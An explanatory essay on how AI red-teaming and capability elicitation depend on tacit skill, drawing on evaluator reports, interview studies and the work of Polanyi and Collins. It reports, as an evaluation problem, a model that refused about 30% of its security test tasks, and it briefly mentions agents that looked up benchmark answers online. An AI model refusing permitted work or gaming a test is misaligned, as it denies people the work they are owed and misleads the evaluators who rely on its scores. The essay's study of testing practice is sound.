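# Tacit skill in red-teaming and testing AI models, and how far it can be written down, examined and certified

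## What does testing an AI model involve, and what is tacit knowledge?

Testing an AI model means setting it tasks, or provoking it, and working out from its behaviour what it can do and how it can fail. The companies that build models do this before release, as do government institutes and independent organisations. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses its findings to inform the government's understanding of AI risk. Yet NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". Until they do, the quality of a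 test depends a good deal on the skill of the evaluator, the person or team that runs it.

### Red-teaming and capability elicitation

Red-teaming is the attempt to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that its makers can find and fix its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

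CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains red-teaming with the example of a bank vault. Before the bank hires a team to break in, it has to decide which kind of thief the team should imitate. The team needs lockpicks and rope to test the building, but personnel files to test the staff, and a tester who plans to talk a clerk into opening the vault shouldn't carry lockpicks. Red-teamers call the result of this decision a threat model, which describes the system, the weakness in question, and the people and circumstances that might expose it. For a general chatbot, that person might be a user who relies on the model's false legal advice in court, rather than an attacker.

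Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The evaluator is looking for the upper limit of the model's ability rather than for misbehaviour. A model that fails a problem on a single attempt may solve it once the evaluator gives it a command line, or collects several answers and keeps the best. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls the work "part science, part craft". NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, adds that elicitation does not always aim for the upper limit, because some tests measure how a model will perform under ordinary conditions. For dangerous abilities, the upper limit is usually what matters. Elicitation and the search for misbehaviour also overlap in practice,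 because a model that refuses a dangerous task reveals little about its ability, and the evaluator has to deal with the refusal before finding the upper limit.

One successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, and one genuine success proves that a model has an ability. In both cases, failure proves much less. When a red team finds nothing, the model may be secure or the team may lack skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as a pillar of risk assessment but also warns that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

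The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model doing and what the model could do if someone tested it better. Nobody can measure this gap directly, because nobody knows the best the model can do. An evaluator who beats an earlier score shows only that the gap was at least as large as the improvement. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's own capability test as a lower bound, which an outsider can exceed with better software, more computing power or "different intuitions about the model's strengths". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which likewise regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If a publication leaves out how the testers elicited a capability, its claim about the model "is really just a claim about a testing configuration",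 according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes one evaluation in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The nine models in it came out between February 2024 and May 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the steps are still much the same.

The evaluators began with 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, security puzzles in which the solver has to recover a hidden string of text, the flag, from a practice computer system. These are easy to mark because a flag is either right or wrong. But somebody still had to decide that puzzles with clear answers can stand in for the government's concern, damage to real systems. NAAIMES warns of this tendency to favour tasks that a machine can mark.

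The next step was writing the prompt, the text that a model receives at the start. In 144 words of standing instructions, UK AISI explained that the model would work without a human user, described its tools, and urged it to be analytically rigorous, creative, knowledgeable and tenacious, adjectives that were not derived from any rule.

A model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task, and a model running inside a scaffold is an agent. UK AISI's scaffold ran a simple loop. After each message from the model, the software checked for a request to use one of five tools. If there was one, the software ran the tool and added the output to the conversation. Otherwise, it added a stock line telling the model to continue. The model then wrote its next message.

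The loop ended when the agent submitted the right flag, when the conversation grew longer than the model could take in at once, or when the model had read and written a total of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments). This last limit is called the token budget. A larger budget, such as 25 million tokens, would allow longer runs but cost more, and NAAIMES leaves it to the evaluator to balance thoroughness against cost.

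A model's behavior varies from one attempt to the next, so each model tried every task ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs. Every run produced a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Many transcripts exceeded 10,000 words.

UK AISI counted a task as solved if the model found the flag at least once in ten attempts, and on that rule the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks. The choice of rule can greatly change a score. If an agent has an even chance of success on each of five independent tries, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.5⁵) but only about a 3% chance of succeeding every time (0.5⁵). An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the at-least-once rule suits a test for misuse. An airline wants its booking agent to be right every time, and the airline test that Kirgis and colleagues examined requires success on every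 try.

The evaluation now has a pass rate, which shows how often agents fail but not why. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists this limitation first. The evaluators therefore read a sample of failed runs, then searched the whole set for what they had noticed. One model had refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. It had typed its apologies into the tool for submitting flags, which it called some 60,000 times over 710 attempts. UK AISI described this as a serious fault in its own results and concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused. Other models worked for a while and then gave up, or gave the user a list of things to try. The evaluators suspected that better prompts might help with some of these failures, but they could not tell from the data whether the cause was the prompt or a limit of ability.

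The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, give a smaller example, in which a bug in the agent's software cuts off the task instructions. Suppose the task is to tidy a file of sales figures and save the result under a particular name, but the software passes on only the first half of the text. The agent tidies the figures, finds no instruction about saving them, and stops. The marking program does not find the named file and records a failure. If the test is run ten times, the agent fails every time, which looks like firm evidence that it cannot do the job.

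Anyone who opens the transcript can see that the instructions break off in the middle, and the repair is easy. But the evaluator has to find the zero odd enough to open the transcript, and then read the instructions, which she believes she already knows, instead of skipping ahead to the agent's mistakes. The zero is an artifact, a result that comes from the test's set-up and is not evidence of the ability she wanted to measure.

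Artifacts of this sort are not rare. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the airline test's 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents had scored below 2% on the flawed half. Some of that rise follows from the method, because the search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, but people confirmed each flaw by hand. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, reports that log analysis revealed a major bug in one scaffold, and the researchers dropped that scaffold's results. Errors can also inflate scores, as happened when agents looked up benchmark answers online.

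Finally, evaluators have to decide when they have tried hard enough, which is perhaps the hardest decision to reduce to a procedure. In its guidelines, METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they don't expect another team to do much better. This declaration is as much about the evaluators' own judgement as about the model. METR called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

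### Polanyi and Ryle on skill

NAAIMES advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed or anomalous runs, and to look for unexpected behaviour. The advice is sound, but it helps only evaluators who already know what to expect. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that a skilled person uses it but has not stated it, or cannot state it, in full.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot say how. She may have a mistaken theory of how she balances and still ride perfectly well. The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", is from his book *The Tacit Dimension*, according to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*.

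Polanyi explained this by where the cyclist directs her attention. She attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts, which she knows only through what they contribute to staying upright. If she attends to the acts themselves, she can no longer ride properly, much as a batsman misses the ball when he looks at his bat. Polanyi thought that diagnosis has the same structure. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. He also wrote about what he called the art of testing. A doctor who taps a patient's chest has to tap well, feel and listen at the same time, and then interpret the result alongside other tests. An evaluator's work involves a somewhat similar mix of acting, observing and interpreting, using prompts and transcripts.

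Polanyi accepted that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, which can help in training, but he thought such studies were always incomplete because the learner still has to find the knack of combining those acts. He also thought people can teach a skill without putting all of it into words, because when a lesson depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort, the pupil discovers something the teacher could not tell. Tacit knowledge therefore includes what nobody has bothered to write down as well as what nobody could write down. The sociologist Harry Collins later divided it into three kinds according to why it is unstated.

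In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing a fact from knowing how to do something, which is an ability. He argued against the view that a practical act is intelligent only because the person also considers some truth or rule. His main argument is that this view leads to an infinite regress. People can consider a rule well or badly, since they can pick the wrong rule or misjudge how it fits the case. If considering a rule well required considering a further rule, then considering that one well would require another, and nobody would ever act.

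An evaluator can memorize the rule "before you report a failure, check that the set-up did not cause it" and still apply it badly, by checking the wrong things or stopping too soon. Her employer can add a rule about what to check, but she can apply that one badly too.

Philosophers still argue about this. Intellectualists hold that know-how is a grasp of truths, which the skilled person need not rehearse inwardly, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that appealing to such mental states begs the question against Ryle. The dispute matters little for AI testing. The regress suggests that no manual can supply the skill needed to use it competently, but it doesn't establish how much a manual can supply. That may range from next to nothing to nearly everything, depending on the skill, and can only be determined from evidence about the particular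 skill.

### Writing down, examining, certifying

People who call a skill tacit often take this to answer three questions at once:

- Can someone write the skill down, in a form that others can use without its author? (This is codification.)
- Can an examiner find out whether a particular person has it?
- Can outsiders, who saw neither the person's work nor the examination, rely on a certificate that vouches for it?

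A skill can be examined even if it cannot be written down. A driver cannot say how she judges a gap in traffic, but an examiner can test her judgement by watching whether she pulls out safely. He needs only a road that calls for that judgement and an outcome he can recognise as good or bad, not a theory of how she does it. Some countries add a written test on the rules of the road, which covers the part of driving that can be written down, but nobody gets a licence for passing that test alone.

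A rule can also be easy to write down but hard to check. NAAIMES tells evaluators not to tune their prompts on the test items they use for the final score, and ranks breaking this rule among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. An examiner who sees only a finished report may be unable to tell whether the evaluator followed the rule.

Certification requires more than a good examination. A certificate is useful only if performance in the examination predicts performance on later cases, the skill stays current, and people who cannot check the issuer's judgement trust it. A colleague of ten years may know that an evaluator is good but have no evidence to show a regulator. A driving licence benefits from roads that change slowly, whereas AI models change within months. A driving examiner can also see when a driver hits the kerb, but an examiner of evaluators often does not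 know what the model can really do, because the evaluation was supposed to find that out. CSET notes that, in the absence of anything better, recruiters of red-teamers can use education, career experience, research impact and reputation, all of which it considers noisy signals.

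## How do practitioners say they find a model's failures?

Since late 2022 several research teams have interviewed red-teamers about their work, and a few red-teamers have published accounts of their own. These interviews and accounts are good evidence of how red-teamers work and how they learn from each other, but much weaker evidence that their intuitions are right.

### The first red-teamers

For the earliest of these studies, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They started with the people most active in online discussions of how to make language models misbehave, and asked each of them to suggest others. The group included senior research scientists, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. After the first interview, the researchers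 began asking people to share their screens and try to break a model while thinking aloud. They hoped this would bring out tacit knowledge, since people who can't describe their method in the abstract may still be able to comment on it as they work.

The activity had no settled name, and interviewees offered more than 20, from "fairness evaluation" to "spellcasting". The researchers chose "red teaming" and described it by five features. People who do it look for a model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand, build on each other's discoveries, and have an "alchemist mindset". The lack of malice and the manual work partly reflect the choice of interviewees, because the researchers wanted to study manual work and looked for people who shared their results openly.

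The alchemist mindset is more exploratory. An interviewee identified as P19 compared the work to mixing things without knowing what they do and seeing what works. He disliked the word "toolbox", because people usually know what a tool is for, and preferred to call what he had a pile of powders and potions. He thought this attitude stopped him from believing his own hype about the models.

P14 said he had a fair amount of intuition about what a model could do, and that much of the work was "being able to make snap judgments about what techniques will work". If he is right about himself, he can often tell which approach will succeed before he tries it, which sounds like the tacit skill of Polanyi's cyclist. P19 claims no such foresight, and someone who tries things until one works may have only patience. Inie and colleagues treat talk of intuition, alchemy and magic alike as signs of tacit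 knowledge, which seems hasty.

Their explanation of why intuition matters is more persuasive. They borrow the idea of a "wicked problem" from planning theory, meaning a problem with no complete list of possible solutions and no clear rule for when to stop. Red-teamers stop when the output seems good enough. Each task is also nearly unique, because either the goal or the model is new. Amateurs mostly spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on one attack and seldom planned it. They used what Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, called reflection-in-action, in which a practitioner tries something, attends to what happens, and revises her idea of the problem while still working on it. P07 described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two, on a question he had never meant to pursue. Most of the interviewees persisted out of curiosity and for fun.

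So much happens in the moment that anyone who wants to learn from it later needs good notes, but most interviewees didn't have them. P01 said he kept his records partly in his head and partly in a jumble of documents. Many interviewees thought they should be more organised.

Know-how spread through small online groups. P19 estimated that about a dozen people were active on Twitter, and compared their exchanges to improvised theatre, in which one person picks up another's idea and plays with it. Professionals relied on the same sources. A member of one company's red team said that the team had begun with an academic framework, but went "back to square one" when it turned to language models and did what Twitter users were already doing. Some of what looked like private intuition was therefore shared knowledge that an editor could have compiled, but nobody had.

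Inie and colleagues did some of this editing themselves when they drew up a taxonomy of 12 strategies and 35 techniques from conversations that averaged under an hour each. They report that later taxonomies, built by other researchers from different evidence, mostly overlap with theirs. Majumdar and colleagues also drew on the study for a summary of best practice. So outsiders could record a good part of practitioners' know-how fairly quickly.

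A taxonomy shows a beginner what kinds of things people try, but not which to try on a given model or when to give up on one. P14 said he made that choice by snap judgment. Techniques, the concrete moves in a conversation with a model, also went out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them. Developers blocked some attacks while the study was still running, helped by red-teamers' public posts about their successes. Inie and colleagues call their findings a snapshot and say that many of the techniques they saw no longer work on the most popular models.

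### Deciding what counts as a failure

A red-teamer also has to recognise a failure when she sees one. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in public red-teaming events. One of them, whom they call Emily, said in 2023 that a model failure is a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened". By that definition, finding a failure requires judgement, and people's judgements differ. Practitioners agree fairly easily that a model has failed if it leaks private information. They agree much less about whether it has represented opposing views fairly, so an examiner would find a test on leaks easier to mark.

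*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of these judgements. The researchers interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. They searched for published datasets, ranked the creators by measures such as downloads and citations, and invited 76 of them, rather than relying on referrals. All the interviewees had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and only three came from industry. The interviewers read each person's published work beforehand and asked about particular decisions in it, to make it harder to give an idealised account.

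Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw red-teaming as a search. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the problem is to explore them efficiently, and they judged their work by how often attacks succeeded and how varied the successes were. The other two saw it as classification, in which the researcher decides beforehand what counts as hate speech, for example, and then checks outputs against that label. If a chatbot gives a cruel answer that fits none of the chosen categories, a researcher who is classifying may have no way to record it, whereas one who is searching may record it as a new kind of failure.

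Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this difference to practitioners' training, tracing the search view to reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) and the classification view to language processing. Their data support this only loosely, since 12 of the 14 interviewees who gave their expertise as language models or language processing took the search view. Background may influence which view people take, but the habits of the field as a whole seem to matter more.

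Practitioners also use judgement in choosing prompts, and another careful person could have made any of the following choices differently. P2 filled his dataset mostly with requests for illegal advice, because he thought they were more serious than fake news about celebrities. P1's team, building a dataset about social stigmas, consulted people and papers and then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. P7 removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used collection because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright.

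Checking the results is no simpler. A prompt may work once and then fail, or a model may refuse in its first sentence and comply in its third. P10 pointed out that an alarming answer can be inaccurate or fictional, and therefore harmless. Telling the difference takes knowledge of the subject, and P8 said that a professional needs to assess answers about poison gas, for example. Yet none of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. P17 could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Some of these difficulties are not a matter of tacit skill, since an employer could give P8 a chemist to consult and P17 an agreed rule to follow.

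Some interviewees had turned part of their judgement into rules. P2 read outputs himself until he saw patterns, then wrote instructions so that a stronger model could mark the rest. P4 still read samples to get "a feeling of how the model is actually behaving", and changed the algorithm in response. Most interviewees trusted human judgement more than automated marking, but most also reported no particular criteria for choosing the human evaluators.

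### Imagination, persistence and employers

People who red-team for a living have managers, unlike the amateurs of 2022, who could follow their curiosity. In their essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) ask who does this work and on what terms, drawing on research into related jobs, especially content moderation. Companies use their own engineers, outside experts, crowdworkers and volunteers. The engineers understand models, but may have little training in language, history, law or ethics, and their employers don't reward them for acquiring it. Some harms will be obvious to them, but others won't occur to them.

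Gillespie and colleagues argue that a good red-teamer needs an "antagonistic imagination", the ability to think like a harasser or a trafficker and then assess the model's responses. They worry that someone who spends her days acting against her own values, even in pretence, may suffer what psychologists call moral injury. They concede that there is little empirical research on red-teamers themselves.

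For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China, some of them recruited through referrals. More than half had under a year's experience. One woman described a senior colleague who had resigned. He had told her that reviewing AI-generated pornography was affecting his sex life. Managers gradually moved women into the work because they believed women were less likely to quit. People who leave for reasons like this take with them whatever they learned and did not write down.

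These interviews also suggest that persistence depends on a tester's managers as well as on personality. One team found that it could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather-forecasting system, and its furious managers ordered the team to stop. Another red-teamer said that by the fifth day of a test his boss was hinting that the defenders should win. These testers stopped for reasons unrelated to skill, which a reader of the final results might never learn.

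Managers also differed in how much they left to red-teamers' imagination. P13, an outside expert on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat those terms. He also recalled a manager telling red-teamers, "Use your imaginations", reasoning that engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. A security specialist in Singh and colleagues' study similarly said that known problems belong in routine checks and that red teams are for finding problems nobody has considered.

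If that is what red-teaming means, some of the skill will always be unwritten, because a discovery becomes a routine check as soon as somebody writes it down, though the unwritten part could be small at any given time. More knowledge doesn't always help. P5 told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

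*How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a first-hand account published by CSET in 2024, attributes one success to several things. The winner, who took the prize for best single submission at the hacking convention, gives most of the credit to understanding what the organisers meant by a "flaw". The winner began by looking for ways past the model's defences. Then a conversation with an organiser, who recommended a blog post and a paper, made it clear that the target was the model card, the developers' published description of what the model does well and badly. The most valuable insight was therefore already in print, and one conversation was enough to pass it on. The winner also credits a general sense of what language models can do and an awareness of which failures would hurt people, which are harder to pass on. Outside encouragement also helped the winner persist, as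 the judges asked for 20 examples when the winner had eight, and there was prize money for going back.

In Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety*, the person who built a red team for harmful content at Google calls the work "a creative exercise" but gives beginners a six-part process, with "Go exploring" as the fourth part.

### Are the intuitions right?

P14 may be an excellent judge of what will work, or he may remember his successes and forget his failures, and an interview can't show which. The live demonstrations were better evidence because the researchers could watch what happened, but the researchers did not count how often people's expectations came true. Recruiting by referral is another problem because people recommend colleagues they admire, often for success stories that have circulated in the same small groups.

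Success also came easily in early 2023. When asked whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, P23 couldn't think of a time his team had failed. When nearly everything works sooner or later, a record of success is weak evidence of skill. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants, in which people without special expertise also managed to get past models' defences. Participants who rated their own knowledge more highly tended to succeed more often, though, so experience probably helped.

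Two years later, at a December 2024 workshop described in CSET (2025), testers from universities, government and companies said the field still had no best practices. CSET wanted a way to judge whether one system had been red-teamed better than another. Without one, practitioners have trouble checking their reputations. All these accounts come from red-teamers and dataset builders, so they are little help with capability elicitation.

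Alvarado Garcia and colleagues accept that observing practitioners at work could uncover tacit aspects of red-teaming that interviews miss. They chose interviews partly because companies and academic teams keep unfinished red-teaming confidential. Interviews are also better at bringing out people's reasons.

A snap judgment is a prediction, and neither method is quite enough to test it. The DEF CON winner expected, before the winning attempt, that it would be easy to get the model to invent things, and was right. But that is only one prediction, and people who lose competitions rarely publish their hunches. In a better test, P14 and a beginner would both write down, before each attempt, whether they expect it to work. If P14 is right no more often than the beginner, his snap judgments show confidence rather than skill.

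## Which kinds of tacit knowledge does the work use?

If P14's snap judgements turned out to be good, his employer would want him to write down how he makes them. How likely he is to do so depends on why he hasn't already. He may be guarding his methods, nobody may have asked, or he may be unable to say what he notices. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what stops people from stating it: relational, somatic and collective. He worked towards this scheme over nearly 40 years, largely by studying physicists who were trying to repeat each other's work. In his two best-known cases, the physicists were aiming for a working laser or a high reading, so it was fairly easy to see who had the skill.

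### The laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Other groups had reached only about half that pressure. Physicists soon called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

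Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself also failed.

Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing, but never enough for anyone else to do it. No laboratory refused visitors outright, but some scientists answered only the questions they were asked, which kept information from visitors who didn't know what to ask.

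The builders also didn't know which features of their own designs mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A team that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British team filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

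The opposite mistake was also possible. In the 2010 book, Collins recalls working with a laser builder, Bob Harrison, who knew that certain electrical leads had to be "short". Harrison made them short by his own standards, and the laser failed. To get them short enough, he had to mount heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame above the bench. Physicists later worked out that the leads' inductance was what mattered, and the instruction became to keep them to eight inches (20 cm) or less, which a beginner can do with a ruler.

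It may still be possible to write down how to build a TEA laser. The early articles were mostly meant to claim priority, as Collins says, and an article that leaves things out on purpose is poor evidence of how well a full account would work. By 1974 one journal had published a much more thorough account, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

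### The sapphire

The second case is the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which expresses how slowly a crystal's ringing dies away after it is struck. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values as high as 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q, so groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that until the summer of 1999 none of them got above about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the Russian figure, and that some people in the West had begun to doubt the Russians.

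The experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, make it vibrate with an electric field, switch off the field, and track the fading vibration with a laser. Energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the crystal look worse than it is, so mistakes usually give a reading that is too low. Clumsy attempts to elicit a model's capabilities also usually underestimate them.

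In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and shortly afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then worked for three weeks on a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left behind, tried 20 ways of suspending it, and reached a Q of only 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. They believed him because they had watched him work. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and after 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured a Q above 10⁸. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

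Part of what the Glasgow group had learned was a set of tricks. Checkhov hung the crystal on a very short thread. He used fine silk where they had used steel piano wire, and pumped out the air for about half as long, since a rougher vacuum was good enough for trial runs. The thread also needed a little grease. The Russians had published this in a book that recommends pork fat, but they could not put the right amount into words. Sometimes Checkhov greased the thread by running it behind his ear. The Glasgow group found that this worked with some people's skin and not with others', and began recording in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

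The leader of the Glasgow group thought the main thing they had learned was patience. Previously, they would have been tempted to accept a Q if several runs in one morning had given the same figure. Checkhov would keep measuring for days, making tiny changes to the set-up, before he believed such a figure. An evaluator whose agent has scored zero ten times in a row faces a similar temptation to accept the result.

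Collins gives five reasons why knowledge like this may fail to pass from one laboratory to another on paper:

- People conceal it, or journals have no room for it.
- The two sides attend to different things, so one of them doesn't think to mention what the other doesn't think to ask. Collins calls this mismatched salience, and the short thread is probably an example.
- Someone has to show it, as with the right amount of grease.
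- The skilled person has a habit that matters and doesn't realise that it does.
- Nobody knows how people do the thing at all, as when they speak their native language grammatically.

The fifth reason played no part here, because both groups already shared the language and general habits of physics. The sapphire study is therefore evidence only for the first four, each of which can eventually be overcome by conversation, demonstration or better science. The visits were not strictly necessary either. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, with a tungsten wire. The Glasgow group had also been practising for a year when it succeeded, so its success may not have been due entirely to Checkhov.

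One of his lessons would have been easy to publish. Collins suggests that experimenters report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, the first success took 165 runs over 17 months, and later ones take about seven runs. A reader who had seen those figures would know not to give up after 20 runs. Evaluators could likewise report the hours and failed approaches behind an elicitation score. This would take a few lines and give other teams a better idea of how long to persist.

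### Relational, somatic and collective

In the 2010 book, Collins groups the first four reasons as relational tacit knowledge, which people leave unstated because of their relationships with each other, what they happen to know, or how much work it would take to write down. To illustrate the work involved, he describes an old warehouseman who can find any part in the store but could not list where everything is. His firm could number the racks and compile a catalogue, but it may not bother if he is reliable. People can write down any single piece of relational knowledge, but never all of it at once, because there will always be secrets, wrong guesses about what someone else knows, and things nobody has discovered yet.

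Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body and brain. Polanyi's example is a cyclist who keeps her balance without knowing how. He also gave a rule for balancing. If the bicycle leans by an angle α, the rider should steer towards that side along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, where v is her speed. At twice the speed and the same lean, the radius should be four times as large. An engineer could build a machine to follow such a rule, but a cyclist who is falling over has no time for the calculation. Collins imagines her on a small asteroid with hardly any gravity, where she would topple so slowly that she could look up what to do in a booklet. So somatic knowledge can be written down, but people mostly can't use what is written, at least not at the speed they need.

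Riding a bicycle in traffic takes another kind of tacit knowledge, which Collins calls collective. A cyclist has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and what works in Amsterdam may not work in Delhi. Collins thinks this knowledge belongs to a community, and that individuals acquire it only by taking part and have to keep taking part because it changes. A description of the local habits captures only what he calls a frozen moment. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, he says that people may one day learn to write this kind down, but not by small steps from what they know now. He adds that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but that judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge.

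Collective tacit knowledge is the most disputed kind. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that the evidence shows only people interacting, and doesn't establish that a community knows anything beyond what its members know. This may matter little for codification, since a newcomer would have to spend time with those people either way. Pinch (2013) questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them. Part of the argument is also out of date. In 2010 Collins used people's ability to read badly scrambled text as an example of what machines could not do in the human way, because it depends on a feel for meaning and context. Language models now read such text routinely. But they learned to do so from vast amounts of human writing, not from a set of written rules, so their success is no evidence that anyone could write those rules.

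Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, raises a different objection, that Collins confuses what a person knows with the task she performs. By Collins's reasoning, a robot that can balance a bicycle makes a cyclist's knowledge less tacit, although nothing about the cyclist has changed. Thornton's objection seems right, and it matters particularly for examinations. An employer who just wants transcripts checked may not care whether a person or a program does it, but an examiner has to care when she is assessing a person.

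### Where evaluators fit

Collins based his scheme on laboratories, bicycles and bakeries. Applying it to people who probe AI models takes some interpretation, and their work fits some categories better than others.

Much of red-teamers' know-how is relational, meaning that it could be written down but hasn't been shared. It includes the records P01 keeps in their head and the information companies keep confidential. The DEF CON winner needed a conversation to learn what the organisers wanted, which looks like a case of mismatched salience, where one side doesn't realise what the other needs to be told.

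Unrecognised habits are harder to find in interviews because people don't know they have them. Suppose an evaluator lets each command her agent issues run for ten minutes, because she used to work on a slow computer. Her colleague's limit is one minute, which cuts off the agent's longer searches. Her agent scores higher, and neither evaluator knows why. Neither includes the limit in a report, because it seems too dull to mention.

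If the colleague copies her scaffold, he gets the right setting without learning that it matters. In a passage that Thornton quotes, Collins describes some laser builders who got short leads in the same way, by copying a design that worked. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge, since nobody involved knew anything about the leads. Whether or not it does, evaluators can pass it on much more easily than physicists could, because a file, unlike a smear of lard, can be copied exactly. The relational part of their skill should therefore be the easiest part to share, if employers allow it. But nobody will think to change the limit when a new model needs a different one.

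The somatic kind is a more awkward fit for desk work because the word suggests muscles, but Collins also includes the brain. His examples include touch typists, who may be unable to write out the layout of the keyboard, and chess masters, who recognise patterns of play that they can't fully explain. Similarly, an evaluator who has read thousands of transcripts may stop at one before she can say what is odd about it. Perhaps the agent solved a hard puzzle in three steps, and on a closer look she finds that someone had left the answer in a file the agent could open.

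So desk work can qualify. But a transcript stays still, so a beginner with a good list of warning signs can spend all afternoon on one, just as a cyclist on the asteroid has time to follow written rules. The time pressure returns with volume. If UK AISI's 6,390 transcripts averaged 10,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two working years, to read them all. Evaluators have to skim or take samples, so how quickly they notice things matters a great deal.

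Even so, the somatic part may be smaller than it feels. Once the evaluator has found the stray file, she can probably say what caught her attention (too few steps for such a hard puzzle), and a colleague can write a program that flags suspiciously short successes. That cue was relational, but she could not have known this beforehand because, as Collins points out, all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them. To check whether writing the cue down was enough, she can give it to a beginner. It was enough if he then spots such cases as well as she does, but not if he understands it perfectly and still needs to practise on a thousand transcripts before he can use it at speed.

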